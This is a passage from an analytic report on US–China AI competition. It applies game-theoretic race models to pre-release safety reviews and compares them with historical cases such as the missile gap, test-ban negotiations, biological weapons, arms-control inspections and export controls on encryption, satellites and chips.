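Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include government rules, but one is easy to add. Suppose the leader's government sets a minimum safety level, the laggard's government does not, and the leader does no more than the rule requires. The numbers above then give the following results.

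| Leader's minimum safety level | Who wins | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.3 | Laggard | Just under 0.1 | About 90% |
| 0.5 | Laggard | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |
| 1 | Laggard | Just under 0.8 | About 20% |

The weak rule is the most dangerous because it makes the leader lose the race, and the laggard wins with fewer precautions than the leader would have taken. The strictest rule also makes the leader lose, but it slows the leader so much that the laggard can win while taking most precautions. In this model, a one-sided rule changes who wins, but in all three cases the laggard is more careful than it was without a rule.

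The leader would still reject even the strictest rule, because it gets 0.25 on average without a rule and only about 0.16 with complete safety. The second figure is lower because there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival wins safely, an outcome the leader values at only 0.2. An American official who regards a Chinese victory as almost as bad as a disaster could therefore oppose a rule that made disaster much less likely.

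### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the probability of disaster when teams know less. The table gives the results of their formulas for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities the teams could be randomly assigned.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, enmity is at its maximum (*μ* = 3, *e* = 1) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
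| Skill matters little, enmity is moderate (*μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when neither team knows any capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a risk-taker wins only if the other team is weak too. When both capabilities are public, even two strong teams take risks if their capabilities are close. Public knowledge is therefore the most dangerous case in the first row, but in the second row it is safer than private knowledge.

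Published evaluations, such as CAISI's reports on Chinese models, make the gap between the two countries more widely known. The figures in the table are averages over many possible gaps, so an individual report need not make the race more dangerous. CAISI's estimate of how far DeepSeek's V4 lags was four times DeepSeek's own. In the formula Δ/*e*, a gap four times as large allows the leader four times as much safety, up to the maximum. If both sides had believed DeepSeek's figure, a credible report of the larger gap would have made the race safer, while a report that the two countries were level would have made it more dangerous.

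Armstrong's model also assumes that the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replace that rule with one that lets the state with the lower score win by luck. Their model includes a parameter, *m*, called decisiveness, which is the extent to which a small advantage settles the race. If one state's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*md*</sup>), where e is about 2.718. A state with a score advantage of 0.2 wins about 73 per cent of the time when *m* is 5 and 88 per cent when it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the same as Armstrong's.

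Public knowledge of where each state stands in the race is less dangerous when luck plays a larger part in the outcome. If a small advantage barely changes the odds of winning, two states that discover they are level have little reason to cut corners. A state that discovers it is far behind may still stop trying to catch up. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness, or how much an advantage improves the odds of winning, was above about 6. At that level, a state with a score advantage of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time.

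Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate the danger of openness, since the public launch of Sputnik made the United States hurry when the two countries were close. They chose both cases to illustrate their model, not to test it. But the missile race is a good reason to want independent checks on what developers and governments claim about their own AI.

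In their model, if one state worries less about disasters than the other, the more cautious state also lowers its own safety level to stay in the race. An American official who believes that China is careless therefore has a reason to lower American safety standards. Evidence that Chinese developers test seriously would weaken that reason.

### Laggards, waiting and hidden models

In Armstrong's model, a close race is the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a close race can instead be safer when states can either deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or can tolerate losing. A capable laggard that badly wants to win may deploy early, because it expects to lose if it waits. If such a laggard catches up, it can compete with a version it understands better, which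 lowers the shared risk.

China, whose models are only months behind, fits the description of a capable laggard. If its leaders see losing as intolerable, a larger American lead could make them less careful, so widening the lead may not always improve safety. But a lead so large that China saw no chance of winning could make it more cautious.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the claim about laggards, because it links unsafe choices to being behind. In each round the unsafe choice had a higher payoff whatever the other player did: 2.4 against 1 if the other played safe, and 2 against 0.6 if the other played unsafe. But each unsafe choice added to the risk of losing everything. A player could expect 59 points if both always played safe. If both always played unsafe, the expected score was 68 points multiplied by the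 chance of avoiding that loss, which was worse for both once the risk of losing everything passed about 13 per cent. Players in such a game lose points, so the experiment is only weak evidence of what governments would do when national security is at stake.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase the total risk, because states may deploy something they previously thought too dangerous. In the two-by-two game, for example, when skipping tests carries a one-in-five chance of a 60-point accident, both states may test, and no accident happens. If researchers reduce the chance to one in 20, the expected loss from skipping falls from 12 points to 3, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both states skip, and the chance of an accident rises from zero to 5 per cent. If researchers reduced the chance much further, to one in 1,000 for example, the states would still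 skip, but the danger would be small. The worrying case is therefore partial progress on safety, as it was the weak rule in Armstrong's model.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result about safety research. Written after Amodei's call to pace the frontier, it models two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, below 1. A disaster can happen only while the better model is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits.

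The outcome depends on three quantities besides *g*. The first, *λ*, is how likely a disaster is per unit of time once the better model has passed what safety research can handle. The other two are *α*, how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β*, how strongly its rival's progress lowers them.

| Disaster risk | What can be an equilibrium | Example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 |
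|---|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing; lasting pacing cannot hold | *λ* below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing | *λ* from 0.5 to 1 |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing; racing whatever happens cannot hold | *λ* above 1 |

If safety research moved at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing could hold at much lower levels of risk. Safety research here lets firms move forward safely sooner, so they lose less by waiting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, it gives states less reason to wait because it makes a risky technology safer to deploy immediately.

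Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different result from Armstrong's about secrecy. When a firm can hide its newest model until release, it can build a lead before its rival notices, so breaking a tacit agreement to slow down becomes more attractive. At intermediate levels of risk, the agreement survives only if the delay before release is short enough. Teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can use information only to adjust how many corners they cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond by racing, and that threat helps keep both firms to the slower pace.

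By this logic, an American review could make mutual restraint slightly harder, because it may hold back a finished model for 30 days, during which Beijing cannot see how far American developers have got. Washington could remove much of that problem by disclosing that a model was under review and roughly how capable it was. But this would also give China the kind of information that, in Armstrong's model, is dangerous in a close race. Which effect matters more depends on whether the two countries are trying to restrain each other or simply racing.

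*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that could hold without outside enforcement. The laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between the two. Washington is unlikely to offer such a trade soon, because it is trying to stop Chinese companies from learning from American models.

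### How well the assumptions fit the two countries

Some of the simplifications in these models matter for policy. Armstrong's model has a single finish line, after which the loser's AI no longer counts. In practice, American and Chinese companies release one AI model after another, and many customers use Chinese models even when better American ones exist. If being first with any single AI model is worth little, enmity and decisiveness are probably low, and both governments can take more safety precautions. The single-winner assumption fits better if AI systems begin to improve themselves so fast that a small lead becomes permanent. Governments would take more risks even if they only believed this was about to happen.

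Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when both countries release models, because the loser's mistakes can also cause a disaster. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer of them.

The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu also assume that each unit of safety always takes one unit off a team's score. The American review probably lowers the score by less, because development can continue during it. If each unit of safety took off only a quarter of a unit, the leader's safety level would be Δ/(0.25*e*), or 0.2/0.2 = 1 in the example above. The chance of disaster would then fall from 75 per cent to zero. This is the best argument from these models for designing reviews that do not interrupt development.

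A state is not a single actor, either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the existing race to human-level AI is mainly between companies based in the United States. Armstrong's formula for public information suggests that more competitors make disaster more likely. If *μ* equals *e*, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. A review that every American developer had to pass could reduce the pressure they put on each other to cut corners, even if China did nothing in response. The current review is voluntary, so a developer that takes part may still worry about one that does not. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party also competes to stay in power, which can lead it to make short-term choices that are bad for the country.

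China may not be in the race these models describe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It warns that China may feel compelled to race if the belief in a race takes hold. In an assurance game, such a belief can be self-fulfilling, because each state skips its tests if it expects the other to.

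Finally, the teams in Armstrong's model already know how dangerous their AI is, whereas real governments can learn more about the danger from testing. If two governments thought the loss from an accident would be 10 points and their tests showed that it would be 60, they would move from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game. A reassuring result could move them the other way.

A published evaluation can therefore reveal both how close the race is and how dangerous the technology is. A government that wanted to warn others about the dangers without revealing how close the race is could publish its findings on models that escape test environments or follow hijackers' instructions, and keep its capability rankings private. Separating the two would be much harder for hacking, because the same score shows how dangerous a model is and how far its developer has advanced.

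## What arms control and earlier technology controls show

### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of dangerous secrecy, and it is also a well-documented case of a state overestimating its rival. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. That December, American intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet ICBM programme had "an extremely high priority" (CIA, 1975). The "missile gap" was the difference between the number of missiles the United States planned to build and the number its analysts expected the Soviet Union to build. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the forecast of Soviet missiles "reasonable, although erroneous".

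The CIA's 1968 draft talking paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* maintains that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blames the impression that Soviet missile and space successes made on officials and the public. The agency had an interest in sharing the blame. British analysts had very similar intelligence but forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately, so the Americans' assumptions were at least part of the problem.

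Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credits photographs from the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites with settling whether the Soviet Union led the United States in missiles. In January 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, looked through the Corona pictures himself and saw none of the large Soviet launchers, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. By September an intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at no more than 25 ICBMs, when the true number was about four.

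The build-up continued anyway. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and early in 1961 he sped up the Minuteman and Polaris programmes. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for Soviet weakness, and the Soviet Union then built ICBMs until it passed the American total around 1970. Washington had accurate information within four years, but by then it had committed money and made political promises.

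Americans could overestimate Chinese AI in the same way if they relied on Chinese companies' claims. DeepSeek, for example, claimed a much smaller lag for its V4 model than CAISI found. Tests like CAISI's can correct such claims, as satellite photographs might have done in 1957. But testers can measure only the models they can reach, so they can't rule out better models inside Chinese laboratories the way a photograph could rule out a launch site. The missile case also offers no evidence on how much a review would slow a country down, since neither side was holding missiles back for safety tests.

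### The test moratorium and the 1963 treaty

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause lasted until September 1961, although no inspectors checked it.

The negotiators could not agree on inspections. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections, where the United States had suggested 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew that offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also attributes Soviet resistance to a fear that spying would expose the leaders' vastly exaggerated claims about how many weapons they could deliver. Those claims had fed the American belief in a missile gap.

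The Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium first. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled that Khrushchev told scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. Khrushchev was then in a confrontation with the West over Berlin. The National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure in Washington, too, to end the pause so that the United States could test low-yield battlefield weapons. This evidence doesn't support the idea that Soviet leaders resumed testing only because American restraint had given them an opening.

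Still, the Soviet Union got a head start by preparing in secret. By the end of October it had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. Kennedy ordered underground tests in September, but American tests in the atmosphere did not begin until the following April. This head start fits Amodei's warning that a broad agreement to slow AI would create an enormous incentive to cheat.

The negotiators eventually agreed on a nuclear test ban by leaving out the tests they could not verify. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect without inspections. Moscow had just resumed such tests and refused, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. Two years later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and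 in outer space. Underground tests stayed legal, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to stop the development of new weapons.

A similar AI agreement would cover only what each government can observe from outside, such as the behaviour of models already on sale. It would leave out much of what matters most, because a laboratory can train a dangerous model without doing anything as conspicuous as setting off an explosion. The moratorium is also a poor parallel for the American review, which does not ask developers to stop work or depend on China doing the same.

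### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes an American complex that included a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air test site in Utah. In November 1969, after a review begun that May, Nixon renounced developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He kept defensive research.

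The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme after signing it. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

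It is much less certain why Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme. They may have seen a chance to get ahead. Soviet scientists were also promoting the new methods of genetic engineering, which gave the military a reason to expand the programme regardless of what Washington did. Or Soviet leaders may have doubted that Nixon had really ended the American programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had just hidden theirs better. American intelligence had fed Moscow false information that a secret American programme still existed. Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, at about the time this disinformation arrived, but the timing alone does not prove that they acted on it. Most of the witnesses worked in Biopreparat, where even managers lacked the clearance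 to know how the leadership made such decisions.

The difference between these motives matters for the AI debate. If Soviet leaders believed that Nixon had stopped and saw an opening, restraint invited competition. If they thought he was lying, the problem was credibility, and a secret review run by an intelligence agency has the same problem. The case is good evidence that a state can sign a safety agreement and break it on a huge scale, but it is weak evidence about pre-release testing. Nixon gave up a weapon altogether, while an American developer whose model is reviewed keeps the model and can sell it. Giving up the weapon was also easier for Nixon because the United States still had its nuclear weapons.

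### Why states rarely accept inspection

The Soviet refusal of inspectors is an example of a wider pattern. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, when arms races are expensive and both sides should usually gain by holding back. The usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

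"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" attributes the scarcity of agreements to a transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to be thorough enough for one side to trust the other, yet limited enough that the inspecting side does not gain a military advantage worth exploiting. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. Let *t* be the chance of catching a secret build-up. A deal has to meet two conditions:

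- *t* must be high enough that cheating does not pay. The minimum rises if the weapon would shift the balance of power a long way, or if the cheat could build it quickly.
- *t* must be low enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than use what its inspectors have learned. The maximum falls if other secrets are kept in the same places.

A deal with inspections is possible only if inspections can catch enough cheating to deter it without exposing the inspected state to attack. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a state would gain 6 points by cheating but lose benefits worth 10 if caught. It would not expect to gain from cheating if inspections caught at least 60 per cent of it. If inspections that catch more than 50 per cent also expose the state to attack, no level of inspection works. If a better method raises the safe limit to 70 per cent, any level between 60 and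 70 per cent works.

In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing except cheating, however tempting it is to cheat. Monitoring can then be as thorough as necessary without putting the state that accepts it at risk.

Coe and Vaynman think most successful arms control agreements depended on states being able to monitor their rivals without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its shortage of military supplies, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1970s, satellites allowed the superpowers to limit missiles in fixed silos.

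Iraq is their clearest case of an honest state refusing inspection. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003.

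The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how a better inspection method can save a deal. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Negotiators settled on narrower visits, with a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided by then that their generals objected to inspections mostly to avoid embarrassment.

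Coe and Vaynman's three settings cover almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is important, but not necessarily the only obstacle. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty mainly because safe inspections are too weak to satisfy them. That explanation doesn't fit Trump's position very well, since he rejects global AI rules in principle, before anyone has proposed a way to check compliance.

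### Sharing tests and access to models

AI is a hard case for this theory. Coe and Vaynman observe that warships should be easier to limit without inspectors than equally powerful cyber weapons, because ships are large and do not look like civilian goods. A model that can attack a computer network looks much like one that helps a programmer. AI is also used throughout the economy, and *The Manhattan Trap* summarises Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) as concluding that technologies with both of these features are the hardest for states to control.

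However, governments can share much about testing without opening a laboratory to inspectors. The table applies Coe and Vaynman's question to five things that Washington and Beijing might exchange. The assessments are inferences from Coe and Vaynman's argument.

| What they exchange | What the other side could check | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of a reportable incident | Whether both sides mean the same thing | Almost nothing |
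| Rules for containing a model during a hacking test | Whether testers take sensible precautions | Some weaknesses of the test environment |
| Scores without the test tasks | Little, unless the other side trusts the tester | How advanced a developer is |
| The test tasks | Whether the tests are serious | What the testers know, and answers a developer could train on |
| An unreleased model with reduced safeguards | The model's abilities | Outputs for distillation and unpatched software flaws |

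Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) reach a similar ranking in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They judge four areas of research by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They find it less difficult to cooperate on protocols and verification research than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know, while evaluations can uncover new information, and tests for biological or nuclear risks may draw on state secrets.

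This complicates Bessent's hope of exchanging "best practices" for testing models before release. "Best practices" could mean protocols, which are fairly safe to share, or the tests themselves, which are not. The two countries' incident channel is near the top of the table and should be the easiest part of their cooperation to maintain.

How much a state can show foreign inspectors also depends on who runs the tests. In Iraq, the same security office was responsible for hiding weapons and protecting Saddam, so the government could not open it to inspectors without exposing his bodyguards. The NSA likewise both tests models and spies on foreign networks, so showing its testing to foreigners would put many other secrets at risk. A civilian body with no intelligence work would have fewer secrets to protect and could show a foreign visitor more.

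A neutral tester could in principle report only whether a model passed. Coe and Vaynman list a third-party monitor as one way to ease the trade-off, but warn that a state may doubt its impartiality or fear that spies will infiltrate it, as the CIA did in Iraq. UK AISI would struggle in this role because it has already tested a Chinese model jointly with CAISI. Alternatively, a technical equivalent of the missile sensor could run an agreed test on a sealed model and release only the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines verification methods that protect trade and state secrets, but lists many of the technical problems as open. It also notes that checks on public AI products would miss private uses such as cyber attacks and unsafe research.

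Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor. During the Cold War, Americans felt their openness put them at a disadvantage, so they asked for inspections, and Moscow resisted. In AI the positions are partly reversed, because Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights while the best American models are closed. By this logic, Beijing should now have more to gain from formal access than Washington.

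### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996 the United States classed strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, as a munition. Software companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, while their American customers could buy 128-bit versions. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The short keys helped American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages.

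Foreign companies sold encryption products that US export controls kept American companies from selling abroad. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government moved most encryption off the munitions list at the end of 1996 and dropped most of the remaining export limits on commercial products in January 2000.

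Under the controls, foreign sellers could advertise stronger protection than American exporters could offer. But the count does not show how many of the foreign products would have existed anyway, since the mathematics was public and foreign banks needed encryption regardless of US policy. The controls also had lasting effects on security. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys the controls had required for exports, so attackers could force a modern browser to use them.

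A few programmers could build good encryption software from publicly known mathematics. A frontier model also requires enormous numbers of chips, which China has struggled to get, so substitutes for American AI are harder to build. The encryption limits were also designed to give foreigners a worse product, while a review before release normally delays the same product for everyone. The closer parallel to those limits in 2026 is the suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which began as a ban on foreign users.

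### Satellites without American parts

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and engineers from American companies joined the accident review. The US government later fined two manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, over information that might have helped China improve its missiles. Congress responded to the episode by moving commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the munitions list, under the State Department's arms regulations (ITAR), in March 1999. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) recounts how the French company Alcatel then began to market satellites without ITAR-controlled parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets.

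Sales figures seem to show that the controls did great damage:

| Measure | Before the transfer | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| American share of satellite manufacturing revenue (Hoffner) | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05; 69% in 2013 |
| American share of communications satellite orders (Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*) | About 80% in the late 1990s | About 50% in 2000 |
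| Alcatel's market share (The Space Review) | About 10% in 1998 | Over 20% in 2004 |

The Space Review also estimates that American manufacturers lost between $2.5 billion and $6 billion after 1999, mainly because of the controls. In a government survey published in 2014, 223 respondents said that American export rules had encouraged foreign companies to offer products not subject to ITAR.

Hoffner thinks the story is mostly a myth. The American share of revenue had recovered by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while the controls were still in force. The industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so the figures for 1996–98 include satellites ordered under earlier munitions controls. The first of Alcatel's ITAR-free satellites did not launch until April 2005, too late to explain most of the fall. The dot-com crash and the bankruptcies of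 American satellite operators also hurt American manufacturers. By 2013 the ITAR-free line was gone. The State Department had found that the line's most profitable model had always contained controlled American parts, for which suppliers had not obtained the right licences.

The order figures are a partial answer to him, because they don't depend on launch dates and they fell as soon as the transfer took effect. A crash explains why the world ordered fewer satellites, but it explains a lower American share only if American manufacturers depended more on the customers who failed than their competitors did, which is plausible. Via Satellite (2000) acknowledged at the time that it might be impossible to say how much of the decline the controls caused, but it was more confident that buyers saw American suppliers as harder to deal with. The controls probably helped European competitors for several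 years, but there is little sign that they permanently ended the American lead.

The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that controlling ordinary satellites as weapons put American manufacturers at a disadvantage with "no noticeable benefit to national security", since buyers could get similar technology elsewhere. When foreign manufacturers avoided American parts, Washington also learned less about what other countries were building. The government took most commercial satellites off the munitions list in 2014 but kept the ban on sales to China.

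### China's answers to American lists and chip controls

China has responded in both ways, with substitution and retaliation. In May 2019 Washington put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Two weeks later China's commerce ministry announced an Unreliable Entity List for foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones for non-commercial reasons or harmed China's interests. The ministry published the rules in September 2020, a day after Washington announced restrictions on the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. The ministry listed no companies until February 2023, when it added Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary for selling arms to Taiwan.

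The name and timing suggest that China imitated an American tool, and the long delay suggests that Beijing wanted to hold it in reserve as a threat. This is a fairly pure case of mirroring, but China was copying a blacklist rather than a safety test.

China's review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, suggests that reviews can do harm. In October 2022 Washington sharply restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a cybersecurity review of Micron's products. On 21 May it announced that the products had failed because of "relatively serious" security problems, and it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. A month later Micron said that about half its sales to customers based in China were at risk.

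The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) described its review of Micron as a security matter but published no technical evidence. The circumstances point to retaliation. Micron had supported the American controls, and Chinese buyers could turn to South Korean or domestic suppliers. The review also opened on the day Japan announced its own curbs on chipmaking tools. Outsiders never saw the findings, so officials may have found a real weakness. Either way, a government can use a safety review to retaliate in a trade dispute, and the target cannot easily prove it.

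The Micron case is a better guide to a hostile Chinese review of an American AI model than to China's reaction to American testing. The CAC reviewed a foreign product sold in China, seven months after the United States cut off supplies. American officials had not been safety-testing Micron's chips at home.

Chinese companies also built substitutes. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which surprised many American officials. But Beijing had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2019, and its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015. The American controls made this existing policy more urgent and gave private Chinese companies, which had often preferred American parts, a reason to cooperate.

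### Export limits compared with safety tests

In each of the commercial cases, Washington kept a product from foreign customers or made it harder for them to buy, which created a market for other suppliers. A domestic safety test does not create that market unless it also keeps the product from foreign customers.

| American measure | What foreigners lost | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption limits | Strong American encryption | Strong products from other countries |
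| Satellite controls | Easy access to American satellites and parts | European satellites marketed as free of controlled parts |
| Huawei listing and chip controls | Chips, software and tools | Chinese substitutes, a Chinese blacklist and probably the Micron review |
| Suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | All access, for 19 days | Talks in China about keeping its own best models at home; no proven link |
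| Pre-release review | Early access, then usually nothing | No Chinese measure clearly aimed at it |

None of these cases involved a country safety-testing its own products, so they don't show that such testing pushes a rival to build substitutes or that it is harmless. China was already building its own models as fast as it could before the American review existed, so any extra effort the review prompted would be hard to detect.

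A review could still become something like an export control if officials regularly used it to deny models to foreigners. Customers abroad would then have the same reason to look elsewhere as satellite buyers did in 2000. They might do so even if refusals were rare, since satellite buyers reacted to the difficulty of dealing with American suppliers. Businesses that lost Fable 5 overnight have a similar reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve. A published promise to treat foreign customers equally after a review would address this concern better than a shorter test. Beijing's draft controls in Announcement 48 could likewise make foreign companies wary of relying on Chinese models.

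### How the AI debate uses these cases

Supporters of cooperation draw mainly on examples from the Cold War. Bucknall and colleagues point out that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, with the Soviet Union. They also cite the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

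Permissive action links are a good precedent for sharing a safeguard that makes accidents less likely without making a weapon stronger. Methods of containing an AI model during a test might be safeguards of this kind. But Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and some AI safety techniques also make a model more capable. The 1988 experiment is the closest precedent for joint testing, because each side let the other try out a measuring method on its territory. It followed three decades of test-ban negotiations and took place while relations were improving quickly, so it is a better precedent for a mature agreement than for the first year of a dialogue.

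*The Manhattan Trap* applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to superintelligence. It accepts that states are unlikely to control AI in general but argues that they could control the development of superintelligence, because the necessary data centres would be too large to hide and would be separate from ordinary civilian AI. On this view, the largest data centres resemble the battleships of the 1920s. They are comparably conspicuous, but companies can train a frontier model and serve ordinary customers in the same building, which makes a data centre more like an aircraft factory of the 1930s. *The Manhattan Trap* also concedes that spreading training over many sites would make control harder.

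It sees such a race as a trust dilemma, so it also argues that checks need not be perfect and that each state only has to be fairly confident the other is holding back. The biological weapons case is a reason for caution. Soviet leaders promised to give up those weapons but kept building them in secret, so at the time they evidently did not regard that race as too dangerous to run. An agreement without inspections could not have revealed this.

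Export controls can slow a rival and encourage it to build substitutes at the same time, and the balance between these effects can change over the years. In the satellite case, European companies built a substitute, but American companies still had the largest share of the market a decade later. Chinese companies have likewise built competitive AI models, yet most estimates still put them several months behind. The satellite case is a reason to doubt two opposing claims about chip controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls on chips and strong protection of model weights preserve the American lead, while China Daily argues that chip controls have already failed.
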